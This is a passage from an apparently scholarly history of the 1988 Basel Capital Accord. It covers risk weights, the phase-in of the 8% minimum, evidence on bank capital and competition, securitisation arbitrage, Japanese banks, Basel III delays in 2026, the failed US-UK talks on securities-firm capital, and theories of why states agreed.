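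The same bank would fall below the minimum under a stricter supervisor. A 10% weight on all home government securities would give it weighted assets of 76 and a ratio of 7.9%. Weights of 10% on short-term securities and 20% on long-term ones would give it weighted assets of 78 and a ratio of 7.7%. This example overstates the usual effect because the bank holds an unusually large amount of government debt. If a bank at the minimum had only a tenth of its assets in such securities and the rest in company loans, a 10% weight would lower its ratio by about a tenth of a percentage point.

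The treatment of commitments gave banks a stronger reason to shorten them. A commitment now added nothing to weighted assets if its original term was one year or less, or if the lender could cancel it unconditionally at any time. If the bank replaced its three-year commitments with one-year ones, its weighted assets would fall to 62 and it would need only 4.96 of capital, even if it expected to renew them every year. The Committee regarded these short commitments as low in risk.

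The Accord also changed the rules on the mix of capital. The bank could now make up its 6 of capital with 3 from each tier, an even split that the US–UK agreement had not allowed, and up to 1.5 of the tier 2 capital could be subordinated debt. The Accord was stricter in one respect because it moved general loan-loss reserves from the unlimited class to tier 2.

### The 8% minimum and the transition

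In its December draft, the Committee preferred a higher figure that banks would reach over time to a low one that banks everywhere could meet at once. Ten countries wanted to announce 8% as a basis for consultation. The other two supported stronger capital but did not want to name a figure until banks had tested the formula. After the consultation and some preliminary tests, all the members adopted 8%, with at least 4% in tier 1.

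Neither text derives the 8% figure from a record of bank losses. It was near the middle of the 7% to 9% range that Japanese officials had expected in March 1987, before the definition of capital was settled. How strict the minimum is depends on that definition, because 8% with broad tier 2 items requires much less from shareholders than 8% in equity.

Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply, and the Committee phased in the definition of capital as well as the ratio.

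| | At the start | End of 1990 | End of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ratio | None, but weaker banks must not let their ratios fall | 7.25% | 8% |
| Share of core capital that tier 2 items could replace | 25% | 10% | None |
| Limit on subordinated debt | None | None | Half of tier 1 |
| Deduction of goodwill from tier 1 | Each country decides | Each country decides | Required |

At the end of 1990, for example, a bank with weighted assets of 100 needed capital of 7.25, and half of that, or about 3.63, had to be core, or tier 1, capital. Tier 2 items could replace 0.36 of that half, so the bank needed only about 3.26 of actual tier 1 capital. Two years later it would need 4. Some countries thought 5% was a reasonable first target for their weakest banks. Each country could also set a higher starting level, apply the stricter rules sooner or keep a higher minimum permanently.

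### An agreement without legal force

The Committee presented the Accord as a statement agreed by all its members, describing a standard that their supervisors "intend to implement", and the central bank governors of the Group of Ten endorsed it. It was not a treaty. The text set no penalty for a country that failed to apply it and gave no court or international body the power to enforce it.

As with the Committee's earlier papers, each country decided how to put the rules into effect. The Committee did not ask for new tax laws or common accounting rules, although it acknowledged that differences in both could distort comparisons between banks. It also limited the standard to banks with significant international business, so a country could leave its purely domestic banks under other rules.

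This left national regulators to enforce the Accord under their own laws, which let them refuse a bank permission to expand or order it to raise capital. Blom reports that banks reacted quietly to the draft, partly because they hoped to win concessions when each country wrote its own version, a hope he says proved mistaken. The Community's members also had to make their national rules compatible with the binding legislation Brussels was preparing.

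## What the Accord did to banks and to competition

When the transition ended in 1992, the average capital ratio was above the 8% minimum in every country on the Basel Committee. The Committee had hoped that the Accord would make international banking more stable and reduce competitive inequality. Before revising the Accord, it asked a working group whether either had happened. The group's report, *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine et al., 1999), reviewed more than 130 papers. It found some evidence that formal minimums had led weak banks to rebuild their capital faster, but no persuasive evidence either way about competition.

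### Capital ratios after 1988

The Dutch central bank assembled average risk-weighted ratios for each country's banks, in percent.

| | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the countries | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Lowest national average | 6.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Highest national average | 11.9 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

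A minimum capital ratio should raise the ratios of the weakest banks and leave the others alone. That is roughly what happened up to 1992, when the lowest national average rose by two points and the overall average by only 0.3. The overall average then rose by another 1.6 points in the next four years, although the minimum did not change. Other causes probably explain much of this later rise. A 1991 law required American supervisors to act against banks whose ratios fell below set levels, and the Swedish government helped its banks rebuild their capital after a banking crisis.

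Jackson and colleagues examined 96 cases, each covering one country in one year from 1989 to 1996. Capital grew in 88 cases and risk-weighted assets shrank in 23, so banks mostly improved their ratios while continuing to grow.

To isolate the effect of regulation, researchers compared banks close to their minimum capital ratio with banks well above it. A study of 94 British banks between 1989 and 1995 found that those close to their required ratio raised it by 0.44 percentage points more per quarter than the others. A similar study of 154 Swiss banks found a very small effect. In the United States, undercapitalised banks raised their ratios by two to eight percentage points more per year than strong banks between 1991 and 1993.

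None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the capital requirement from pressure by lenders and shareholders, who also push weak banks to raise capital. There was no group of similar banks without a requirement. American banks below their national minimum were already catching up with other banks by about 1.4 points a year in the mid-1980s, before the Accord existed. Jackson and colleagues suggest that regulation and market pressure worked together, since a clear common standard made it easier for investors to see which banks were short of capital.

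### Whether 8% was enough

The average capital ratio was already 9.3% in 1988, so many banks already met the new minimum. There is also a historical argument that the minimum was too low to have prevented the bank failures of the 1970s and 1980s.

The argument is strongest for Herstatt, whose foreign currency losses had led to the creation of the Basel Committee. The Accord's weights measured the risk that borrowers would not repay, so a bank could meet the 8% minimum and still take currency positions large enough to ruin it. The Committee did not extend the rules to trading losses until an amendment in 1997.

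The Latin American debt crisis is a less clear case. In June 1982 Mexico, Brazil and Argentina owed the nine largest American banks $31.5 billion. With a 100% risk weight, the Accord would have required about $2.5 billion of capital against those loans, the same as for $31.5 billion lent to thousands of unrelated companies. A 10% loss on the loans would have exceeded that amount, and the banks would have had to rely on capital they held against other loans during a recession, when other borrowers were also in trouble.

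But more capital would have helped. If the banks had lost half of what the three countries owed them, the loss would have taken 69% of their capital in 1982 and 42% in December 1985, after they had nearly doubled their capital. They could have survived the loss in 1985, but it would have left them far below any minimum close to their starting capital ratio. Regulators would still have had to choose between enforcing the minimum and giving the banks time.

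The Bank of England now expects banks to hold much more capital than the Accord required. In its 2026 *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee reaffirmed a tier 1 capital benchmark of around 13% of risk-weighted assets, compared with the 1988 minimum of 4%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because regulators have since changed both the risk weights and the definition of capital, but those changes can't easily explain such a large gap.

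### Two loans with the same weight

Oatley points out that because nearly all company loans carried the same weight, lending to a company with the highest credit rating required as much capital as lending to a heavily indebted start-up. This example compares two loans of 100, using the same 6% deposit rate as before. The interest rates and losses are made up.

| | Safer company | Riskier company |
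|---|---|---|
| Interest received | 7.00 | 8.50 |
| Average yearly loss | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Interest to depositors (6% of 92) | 5.52 | 5.52 |
| Left for shareholders | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| Return on capital of 8 | 16% | 22% |

The riskier loan pays shareholders more, and the bank reports an 8% ratio whichever loan it makes. But if a recession cost the bank 3 on the safer loan or 10 on the riskier one, its capital of 8 would cover only the smaller loss. Shareholders might demand a higher return from a bank that made the riskier loan, which would make that loan less attractive.

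Economists call this regulatory arbitrage, in which a bank exploits the difference between its actual risk and the official measure of it to take more risk without needing more capital. The published data did not show the quality of loans within each risk weight, so it is hard to say how often banks responded to the Accord by choosing riskier borrowers. One study inferred the risk of 219 banks' assets from their share prices between 1987 and 1994. Risk rose at American banks whether or not they had increased their capital ratios, and it fell at Japanese banks. Jackson and colleagues place little reliance on these results because the study did not control for other influences on risk.

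There is better evidence that banks used securitisation, which means selling loans to a separate company that pays for them by issuing securities to investors. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a bank has loans of 200 and capital of 24, a ratio of 12%. It wants investors to finance 40 of a pool of loans worth 42. To make the securities safe enough for investors, the bank lends the separate company the other 2 and agrees to be repaid last, so it bears the first 2 of any losses.

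| What the bank does with the pool of 42 | Capital it needs for the pool | Its overall ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the loans | 3.36 | 12.0% |
| Sells the loans and lends the separate company 2 | 2.00 | 13.9% |
| Has the separate company make the loans itself and lends it 2 | 0.16 | 15.0% |

If borrowers fail to repay 1, the bank loses 1 in all three cases. In the second case, American rules required capital equal to the full 2, because the bank had owned the loans and kept part of their risk. In the third case, the bank had never owned the loans, so the 2 counted as an ordinary loan and needed only 8% capital. The bank sheds some risk, since investors bear any losses beyond the first 2, but losses that large are unlikely if the pool is sound enough for the securities to earn a high credit rating.

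The bank's ratio is 1.9 points higher in the second case than in the first, the same as the rise in the average Group of Ten ratio between 1988 and 1996. Securitisation did not necessarily cause that rise, since banks were also adding capital in most years. But a higher reported ratio did not always mean a safer bank.

By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of securitised loans outstanding, not counting mortgages, which on average was more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Oatley gives a similar share, but of total assets, a much larger base, so the working group's version is probably right. European issues of such securities, by banks and others, grew from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997. Banks also securitised loans for other reasons, such as finding new sources of funding.

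Oatley argues that the Accord may have made banks less safe. It cost banks least to sell their best loans, so the loans they kept were worse, and capital of 8% might no longer be enough to cover them. He adds that a common international rule is harder to fix than a national one, because every country has to agree to the change. A policy analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, claims "broad agreement" among regulators, market participants and academics that the risk weights had made the financial system less stable. Jackson and colleagues, working for the regulators' own committee, concluded more cautiously that arbitrage had started to make capital ratios less meaningful at some of the largest banks.

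### Japanese banks after the share price crash

Japanese share prices began to fall in 1990, which reduced the capital banks could count under the rule admitting 45% of their unrealised gains on shares. The Nikkei index of Tokyo share prices lost nearly two-fifths of its value that year. Jackson and colleagues' table gives the fall as 63.2%, apparently because it divides by the lower price at the end of the year. Unrealised gains made up 93% of the banks' tier 2 capital in 1988, 70% in 1990 and 40% in 1992.

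Japanese banks replaced some of the lost capital by issuing subordinated debt, which also counted in tier 2. They cut their lending abroad by 10% in 1993 and 18% in 1994, or about 26% over the two years. Lending to Japanese industry was flat from 1994 and did not fall until 1998. The banks had close ties to long-standing customers at home and were reluctant to refuse them credit, and they had a large foreign business that they could cut instead.

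Companies want to borrow less in a weak economy, so a fall in lending after a market crash does not show that capital rules caused it. Jackson and colleagues describe how the economists Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren dealt with this problem by studying Japanese banks' lending in the United States between 1988 and 1995. A fall in Tokyo share prices reduced the parent banks' capital but had little to do with how much American companies wanted to borrow. Peek and Rosengren concluded that the loss of capital did reduce lending in the United States, especially by Japanese branches. This fits the way the rules worked, since a branch relies on its parent's capital.

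The effect on Japan's own economy is less certain. One study of 1990–1993 estimated that the banks' reduced willingness to lend lowered output only slightly. Another found a stronger link between bank lending and investment by small and medium-sized companies, which had fewer other sources of credit.

The United States had a similar argument about its recession in the early 1990s. A study of 1990 and 1991 found that American banks with low capital ratios expanded their lending more slowly. Berger and Udell, who used data going back to 1979, found that lending on commercial property slowed more at banks with high ratios than at banks with low ones. That is the opposite of what one would expect if the new capital rules were the main cause of the slowdown.

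Japanese supervisors responded by making the ratios easier to meet, notably by changing the accounting rules for shares, as Chey describes. Suppose a bank with weighted assets of 100 and capital of 8 owns shares it bought for 12 that are now worth 10. If it must record the lower value, it loses 2 of capital and its ratio falls to 6%. If it may keep the shares in its books at 12, it reports no loss and its ratio stays at 8%, so it can go on lending even though it is no safer than in the first case.

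This choice may have been reasonable, because strict enforcement would have made many banks cut lending at the same time in a country already in difficulty. American regulators had made a similar choice in the 1980s when they didn't require large reserves against Latin American debt. But in both cases the published figures made the banks look stronger than they were.

### Whether competition became more equal

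American banks had wanted the Accord to reduce their Japanese rivals' advantage. In *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, Wagster (1996) tested whether investors expected it to. He studied the share prices of 57 banks in seven countries around 18 announcements, from the US–UK agreement in January 1987 to the final Accord in July 1988. He estimated how each bank's shares would have moved with the rest of the market and attributed any difference to the news.

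Shareholders in Japanese banks gained 31.63% over the 18 announcements, while the other six countries showed no significant overall effect. Wagster concluded that the Accord had not removed the Japanese banks' advantage in pricing loans. According to Jackson and colleagues, he also thought investors saw the Accord as accepting the market share that Japanese banks had already won, which reduced the risk of hostile measures against them.

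The result depends heavily on the method, so it is not very secure. An earlier study by Wagster and two colleagues, covering 27 banks in four countries and 12 of the announcements, found that British, Canadian and especially American banks lost value, while the effect on Japanese banks was unclear. Wagster's later study deserves more weight because it covered more banks and used a better statistical model, but it shows only what investors believed before the crash. Quillin's claim that markets saw the Accord as a Japanese victory draws on Wagster's results, so it is not separate evidence.

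Evidence on American banks alone is also mixed. *The wealth effects of the risk based capital requirement in banking* (Eyssell and Arshadi, 1990) found that the shares of large American banks fell on such announcements, and that banks short of capital lost most. Jackson and colleagues note that the result for banks short of capital was significant only for the first of the three announcements, the American regulators' own proposal of January 1986. There was no international agreement yet, so investors may have been reacting to stricter rules at home.

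The Accord's national options seem to have had a limited effect on competition. *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996) found that announcements about the options affected bank share prices, but no country's banks gained or lost systematically. National average capital ratios moved closer together until 1992, but in 1996 they were as far apart as in 1988. Some of that difference arose because banks chose to hold more capital or had stricter supervisors at home, so it is a poor measure of unfairness.

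The size of the differences in capital costs is a more important reason for doubt. Zimmer and McCauley estimated that in the late 1980s shareholders required a return, after inflation, of 12.0% from American banks and 3.2% from Japanese banks. If both banks finance 4% of each loan with equity, the Accord's minimum for tier 1, this gap of 8.8 points makes the loan cost the American bank 0.35 percentage points more. That is close to the 0.40-point disadvantage of Bank B in the earlier example, which had twice Bank A's requirement. A common rule could therefore leave an American bank almost as far behind as different rules had.

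If both banks held 8% in equity, the cost gap would double to 0.70 points, so a stricter common rule can widen it. The estimate probably overstates how long the Japanese advantage lasted, because high share prices make equity look cheap and Japanese prices were about to collapse. Jackson and colleagues also think the overall cost of a bank's funding, most of which comes from depositors and lenders, matters more than the cost of its equity.

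*In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) compared how Japan and the United States implemented the Accord. It concluded that the Accord had not significantly levelled competition between the two countries' banks, because of differences in state protection for banks, accounting, tax and supervision. State protection, for example, had helped Japanese banks with little capital earn top credit ratings. A common capital minimum can reduce this advantage, since state protection is worth more to a bank with little capital, but it cannot remove it.

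Officials were more positive. In a speech for the Boston Fed, Minehan (1994) said the Accord assured "a more level playing field". The rules also favoured American banks in one respect. The Federal Reserve Board (1992) noted that these banks had considerable flexibility in raising tier 1 capital, mainly through preference shares, while many other countries had no market for some such instruments. The Accord made it harder for a country to win business for its banks by openly requiring very little capital, but there is only weak evidence that this made competition between American and Japanese banks much more equal.

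### Adoption by more than a hundred countries

Most of the countries that implemented the Accord had no part in negotiating it. Jackson and colleagues put the number that had implemented it at around 100 in 1999, and Oatley and the Cato Institute both give more than 100.

The evidence is better on how many countries adopted the Accord than on why they did. Chey found outside pressure behind formal compliance in East Asia, and similar pressure may help explain adoption elsewhere. A bank that wanted to open an office in New York or London had to satisfy supervisors there. Lenders could also use the 8% ratio to compare banks, and a bank from a country that did not publish such a ratio might have had to pay more to borrow. Both reasons are plausible for countries with international banks, but they explain less about countries whose banks did almost all their business at home.

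The Accord's national options and lack of penalties also made it easy to adopt, but adopting it did not lower a government's risk weight. The foreign-currency debt of a government outside the OECD with no special IMF lending arrangement carried a 100% weight even if that government applied the Accord in full.

The number of countries that adopted the Accord is a poor measure of how much capital banks held, since other countries' compliance could have been as cosmetic as Chey judged Japan's to be.

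### The founders and the final Basel III rules

The Committee later replaced the Accord with Basel II and then, after the 2008 financial crisis, with Basel III. The United States, which had pushed hardest for a common standard in the 1980s, was slow to apply the later versions. Lyngen (2012) described it as an exception because it had not fully implemented Basel II. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor Britain had brought the last part of Basel III into force.

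One difficult subject is capital for trading losses. Banks can calculate the requirement with a standard formula or, if supervisors approve, with their own models, which usually give a lower figure. A country that makes the models easier to use gives its banks a cost advantage in a business that moves easily between financial centres.

Britain plans to apply most of the rules in January 2027 and those on trading models on 1 January 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, explained the delay in a June 2026 news release, *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*. It wanted to consider how Britain's rules would fit with those of other major trading centres, and it cited its objective of supporting competitiveness and growth. Its head, Sam Woods, said the extra time let it "take account of how they are being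 implemented elsewhere". Two months earlier, *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026) reported that Britain was reviewing the American and European proposals before completing its own.

The European Union made a similar adjustment. According to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*, the European Commission adopted three years of relief starting in January 2027, subject to review by the European Parliament and the member governments. The Commission said delays in other major jurisdictions could put European banks at a disadvantage.

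The American position has changed more. In 2023 the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, led a plan to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 20%. Banks opposed it, and in March 2026 his successor, Michelle Bowman, proposed cutting current requirements by about 4.8% instead. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported in October that Barr, still a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the new proposal because he thought it would increase risks to the financial system. It also reported that the Federal Reserve aimed to finish the rules by the end of the year.

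Bowman told Congress that completing the rules would give banks more certainty when planning their capital, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), published on 1 December. That is a reason to finish soon whatever Britain does. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, had reported in May that the American proposal set no deadline for banks to comply.

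British supervisors are thus waiting on decisions in Washington, while the Americans publicly argue their case mainly on domestic grounds. The two sets of rules still differ despite the wait. Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*, reported in September that trading-risk specialists still thought a series of small differences gave banks more reason to use their own models under the American rules than under the British ones.

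## Securities firms: where American and British regulators could not agree

American and British regulators disagreed over capital for trading losses long before Basel III. In 1987, the year of the US–UK agreement on bank capital, they began looking for a common capital standard for securities firms, which trade shares and bonds for customers and for themselves, but they never agreed on one.

### Five years of talks

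Securities regulators had their own international body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which, like the Basel Committee, could not bind its members. According to GAO's *Securities Markets* (1992), IOSCO's work on capital began in July 1987, when its Technical Committee asked members from France, Japan, Britain and the United States to study the subject. The American member was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's share and bond markets.

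In August 1989 the Technical Committee published general guidelines, recommending, for example, that regulators value a firm's securities at current market prices and require more capital for larger risks. American, British and Japanese rules already fitted the guidelines.

SEC chairman Richard Breeden became head of the Technical Committee in 1990 and made capital his top priority because the Basel Committee and the European Community were also drafting rules. When the securities regulators sent the Basel Committee their proposal, a New York lawyer saw "a tremendous advantage to being first", according to American Banker's *Global meeting soon on securities ratios*.

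By late 1991 the securities regulators had agreed on a single method for bonds. They had also agreed that a firm could count up to $2.50 of subordinated loans as capital for every dollar of shareholders' money, but they still disagreed about shares.

The leaders of the two committees met for the first time in January 1992. The Basel Committee's chairman was now Gerald Corrigan, the New York Fed president who had told Japanese officials about the US–UK agreement in 1986. In their *Joint Statement*, Breeden and Corrigan (1992) announced that regulators could choose between two methods of setting capital requirements for shares. Those who kept the SEC's method would have to show that it never required less capital than the other. Any country could require more than the minimum. A few supervisors had reservations about the percentages.

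In May Breeden (1992) told foreign bankers in New York that he hoped for substantial agreement by the end of the year. But at IOSCO's annual meeting in October he called the proposal under debate "imprudent in the extreme" and "highly unsafe", as Vaughan reported in *Brittan defies US on securities rules*. An emergency committee meeting ended without agreement.

### One portfolio under two methods

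A firm that owns shares has a long position and loses money when their price falls. It can also take a short position by borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. If a firm is long in some companies and short in others, and all share prices fall, its gains on the short positions offset its losses on the long ones.

The SEC gave little credit for this offset. Opening an SEC meeting on 24 November, Breeden (1992) described the SEC's requirement as 15% of a firm's long positions plus 30% of any short positions that exceeded a quarter of the long ones.

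Britain and the Community preferred what regulators called the building-block method, which has two charges. One applies to the gross position (long and short positions added together) and covers the risk that particular companies do badly. The other applies to the net position (the difference between them) and covers a movement in the whole market. For diversified portfolios of easily sold shares, most members of IOSCO's Technical Committee wanted a gross charge of 4% and a net charge of 8%. Britain, France and Japan wanted a gross charge of 2% and the same 8% net charge.

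The table gives the capital each rule would require, in millions of dollars, for three diversified portfolios.

| Portfolio | SEC | Building blocks, 4% and 8% | Building blocks, 2% and 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long 100 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Long 100, short 50 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| Long 100, short 100 | 37.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

The SEC required one and a half times as much capital as Britain wanted for the portfolio with no short positions, and more than nine times as much for the fully hedged one. Once a firm's short positions exceeded a quarter of its long ones, adding more raised its capital requirement under the SEC's rule but lowered it under the building-block approach.

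The hedged portfolio can still lose money. If the shares the firm owns fall by 20% and the shares it has sold short fall by only 10%, it loses 20 and gains 10. That net loss of 10 would use up the capital required by either version of building blocks, but only about a quarter of the SEC's 37.5. Capital of 4 covers the loss only if the shares the firm owns do no more than four percentage points worse than the ones it has sold short.

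The dispute was therefore partly about how far apart share prices could move in a crash. An SEC analysis of a hypothetical hedged portfolio suggested that 2% would not have covered the price movements of the 1987 and 1989 market falls. Officials at Britain's Securities and Investments Board (SIB) told GAO that a test of actual portfolios had shown 2% to be accurate. Both findings could be right if the portfolios differed, in which case the definition of a diversified portfolio would matter a lot. SEC officials said nobody agreed on how best to model diversification. Under the IOSCO proposal each regulator would have set its own definition, so a lenient one could have applied the low charge to riskier portfolios. A hedged portfolio that did not qualify would have needed capital of 16 rather than 8 or 4.

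### Why the SEC refused

The SEC wanted securities firms to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to close quickly and repay their customers. Breeden argued that the rule had worked. An industry compensation fund set up in 1970 had never paid out more than $31.7 million on a single failure, and no customer had lost money within its coverage limits. He also credited the rule's conservatism with bringing large American firms through the October 1987 crash without serious losses.

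The crash is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the largest firms held far more capital than the rule required. In June 1991 the ten largest had many times the minimum, even after the SEC's percentage deductions. They kept the extra partly to attract customers and to be ready for large share issues. In its review of the 1987 crash, the SEC credited both the rule and this voluntary capital, so it is hard to know how firms would have fared with only the minimum.

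In his May speech, Breeden also warned against a race to the bottom, saying markets must not compete for business through "competitive leverage", by letting firms operate with less capital. This is the regulator's dilemma, which had been a reason to reach an agreement in 1987. In 1992 it counted against one, because the proposed minimum was so far below the American requirement that it would have done little to raise standards abroad.

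But under the January understandings, the SEC could have kept its own rule even with a low minimum. Breeden's reasons for objecting so strongly must partly be inferred. If the SEC had endorsed 2% as safe, it would have found it harder to explain to American firms why they needed several times as much. It would also have given up its best argument for higher requirements in London.

American firms were already asking the SEC to relax its rule by recognising more kinds of hedge and counting more foreign shares. The SEC recognised 12 foreign stock exchanges, compared with 80 recognised in Britain, and a share listed on a foreign exchange that the SEC did not recognise generally counted for nothing in a firm's capital. Firms told GAO that these rules could drive business abroad, though GAO found it unclear how much had moved.

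If shareholders expect 16% and other funding costs 6%, as in the earlier examples, holding $37.5 million rather than $4 million against the fully hedged portfolio would cost a firm $3.35 million a year. Using subordinated loans at 8%, up to the proposed limit, would reduce that to about $1.4 million. A firm that chose to hold well above the minimum anyway would lose less.

The SEC could address some complaints without an international agreement. In 1990 it allowed for the longer settlement times of foreign trades, and in 1991 it began to count some Mexican shares. At the November 1992 meeting Breeden proposed cutting the charge on short positions to 15%, the same as on long ones. If the exemption for a quarter of the long positions stayed, the fully hedged portfolio would need 26.25 in capital instead of 37.5, still more than six times what Britain wanted.

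He had little respect for the bank regulators' work either. In *Securities Markets*, a speech in Milan earlier that month, Breeden (1992) blamed the Basel Accord for a 5% fall in American banks' business lending between March 1989 and September 1992, while their holdings of US government securities rose by 71%. Studies of lending in that recession give this claim mixed support. But he was right that the zero weight on government bonds ignored interest rate risk, which bank supervisors had argued over in 1987.

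### What the European Community did alone

The Community could not wait for IOSCO, because it was building a single market. A securities firm licensed in one member state would be able to open branches in all the others under its home country's capital rules. German banks, which traded securities themselves, worried that British firms would operate in Germany with less capital than German law required of banks.

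The Community had based its capital rules for banks on the Basel Accord, but it had no such model for securities firms. British firms and regulators said the requirements in early drafts from 1990 were too high and ignored hedging, German banks said they were too low, and American firms in London threatened to move their business out of the Community.

The European Commission's official proposal was a compromise. Regulators could let banks use the securities rules for shares and bonds held for short-term trading, while loans stayed under the bank rules. Regulators could also give credit for hedging and diversification in much the way Britain did. German officials still objected that banks would find it hard to separate trading from lending, and one British regulator thought the proposal so flexible that some countries might set their requirements too low.

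By the October 1992 meeting, the building-block method was part of the Community's planned Capital Adequacy Directive. Sir Leon Brittan, a vice-president of the Commission, defended it there as new but not unsafe. He said no national regulator, however large its home market, could expect to "impose their system on everyone else". The Commission would review the directive if the Basel Committee and IOSCO found something better, but it was reluctant to make firms hold more capital without good reason. The Community adopted the directive in March 1993, which gave its members a binding common minimum for securities firms, while the United States kept its own rule.

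### The comparison with bank capital

In both sets of talks, American requirements were relatively strict and American companies complained about them, so neither fact can explain why only one set succeeded. The table compares conditions that did differ.

| | Bank capital, 1986–87 | Securities firms, 1987–92 |
|---|---|---|
| National rules beforehand | Britain weighted assets by risk, and American regulators were drafting a similar system | Both countries valued shares at current prices but treated hedges very differently |
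| Recent trouble at home | Latin American debts exceeded the largest American banks' capital | Large American firms survived the 1987 crash |
| Legislature | Congress had ordered minimum capital levels and talks with other countries | Congress had given the SEC new powers at home |
| Foreign competitors | Japanese banks, which reported much less capital | Firms in London, many of them foreign-owned |
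| Lead American agency | The Federal Reserve | The SEC |

Similar bank rules helped because negotiators could agree on risk weights first and leave the minimum ratio for later. IOSCO's 1989 guidelines also left out the numbers, but when regulators turned to shares, the dispute was entirely about the percentages. Britain required less than 2% for diversified portfolios, so even the majority's 4% would have roughly doubled its requirement for a diversified portfolio that was fully hedged.

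The debt crisis had left American bank regulators ready to change their rules, but the 1987 crash persuaded the SEC to keep its own. The collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert in 1990 raised concern about business outside the SEC's capital rule rather than the rule itself. A GAO report of April 1992 urged the SEC to use its powers under the Market Reform Act of 1990 to monitor the unregulated affiliates of American securities firms. Firms already ran their swaps business through such affiliates to avoid high capital charges.

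Congress put less pressure on the SEC to reach agreement abroad. GAO addressed its March 1992 report on the capital talks to five committee chairmen but did not recommend how American regulators should negotiate. It asked the SEC only to consider counting more foreign shares.

The difference in foreign competition probably mattered more. American bankers had wanted regulators to make Japanese banks hold more capital, which required an agreement with Japan, while securities firms mostly wanted the SEC to lower its own requirements, which took only a vote in Washington. They could also operate under London's rules by trading there. In March 1991 foreigners owned 52% of the firms that belonged to Britain's Securities and Futures Association. British regulators had reason to fear losing those firms if they raised requirements, so they too had little to gain from a compromise.

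The SEC also did not have to follow the other American regulators. Bank supervisors had accepted building blocks for shares in the January 1992 understandings, and the OCC and the FDIC had joined the 1987 agreement despite their dissent, but the SEC did not answer to the Federal Reserve or the Treasury. Breeden said in Milan that, unless Congress changed the law, the SEC had "the power to determine the rules of the road" for American securities markets.

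## Why the other states agreed: four explanations

Washington's reasons for wanting an international capital standard are fairly clear. Congress had told the regulators to seek agreement abroad, and American banks wanted their Japanese rivals to bear the same costs. It is harder to explain why other governments accepted a standard that made many of their banks raise capital. Political scientists have given four main answers. Governments may have shared a problem that none could solve alone. The United States may have forced the standard on its competitors. Other countries may have copied New York and London because it was good for business. Or regulators may have wanted an international rule because no domestic one would satisfy both the public and the banks.

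Anyone hoping to repeat the Accord would need to know which explanation is right. Governments that share a problem need evidence and a workable proposal, while a government that plans to force others to agree needs a market they cannot do without.

### A shared problem

Kapstein, who named the regulator's dilemma, attributed the Accord to market pressure, shared knowledge and leadership by powerful states. His argument has five steps.

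1. From the early 1970s banks developed new instruments and practices, and national regulators could no longer monitor the safety of global banks effectively.
2. As regulators learned more about the risks, governments began to discuss them together.
3. Each government also wanted to attract business and keep its banks competitive. This gave it a reason to loosen its rules, which undermined the discussions.
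4. The United States and Britain agreed on a standard first and led the others towards it.
5. The others joined because the standard addressed a problem they shared.

If Kapstein is right, leadership should fail while regulators still see the problem differently and succeed once they agree. The history fits this fairly well. In March 1984 Volcker had the support of a new law and the debt crisis was far from over, but the Basel Committee showed no interest in his plans. In 1986 the Committee published a study of off-balance-sheet risks, which Kapstein considers one of the most important of its kind, and American regulators proposed risk weights like those some European countries already used. Wolfgang Reinicke's history, which Blom summarises, also describes a consensus growing among central bankers from the late 1970s.

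Regulators agreed that safer assets should need less capital and that guarantees should need some capital. They did not agree on what counted as capital, and they did not derive the 8% minimum from evidence about losses. Shared knowledge therefore explains the Accord's method better than it explains the definition of capital or the 8% minimum.

Oatley argues that international banking did not create a new problem for regulators, because each government can still make its own banks hold enough capital wherever they lend. Governments need to agree on which of them supervises and insures a multinational bank, but they can do that without adopting the same capital ratio.

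One reply is that a weak bank in one country can damage sound banks elsewhere. Beth Simmons reports in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that claims on other banks averaged about 58% of total assets in the countries reporting to the Bank for International Settlements between 1983 and 1997. If a bank has assets of 100, capital of 5 and 58 lent to other banks, losing 9% of those loans would make it insolvent. But a supervisor can limit its banks' lending to weak foreign banks without waiting for foreign governments to change their rules.

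Kapstein's better reply is the regulator's dilemma, in which foreign competition pushes a strict regulator to relax its rule. Oatley accepts that different rules move business between banks but sees this as a matter of who gains and who loses. So they disagree mainly about whether regulators give in to the pressure. American regulators did not give in when they set minimum ratios on their own in 1985, but those ratios left out guarantees, a business in which American banks competed directly with foreign ones.

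Oatley proposes that governments agree on broad objectives, write their own rules and review one another's results. The Committee had already tried something similar when it compared national capital ratios, but this did not lead to a common standard.

Blom faults Kapstein for paying little attention to conflicts among banks and between supervisors. This is only partly fair, since Kapstein did describe how the desire for competitive banks got in the way of agreement. A bigger weakness is that Kapstein's idea of leadership is broad enough to cover going first, persuading and threatening. The headline of an August 1987 newspaper report he cites attributes Japanese banks' new capital to American and European pressure. If leadership includes pressure of that kind, almost any agreement that large states start would confirm his explanation. His notes also cite interviews in early 1988 with Federal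 Reserve officials, who had good reason to describe their own part in the talks as leadership.

### A rule that shifted costs

In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), Oatley and Nabors reject the assumption that governments sign agreements because all of them gain, and they explain the Accord without it.

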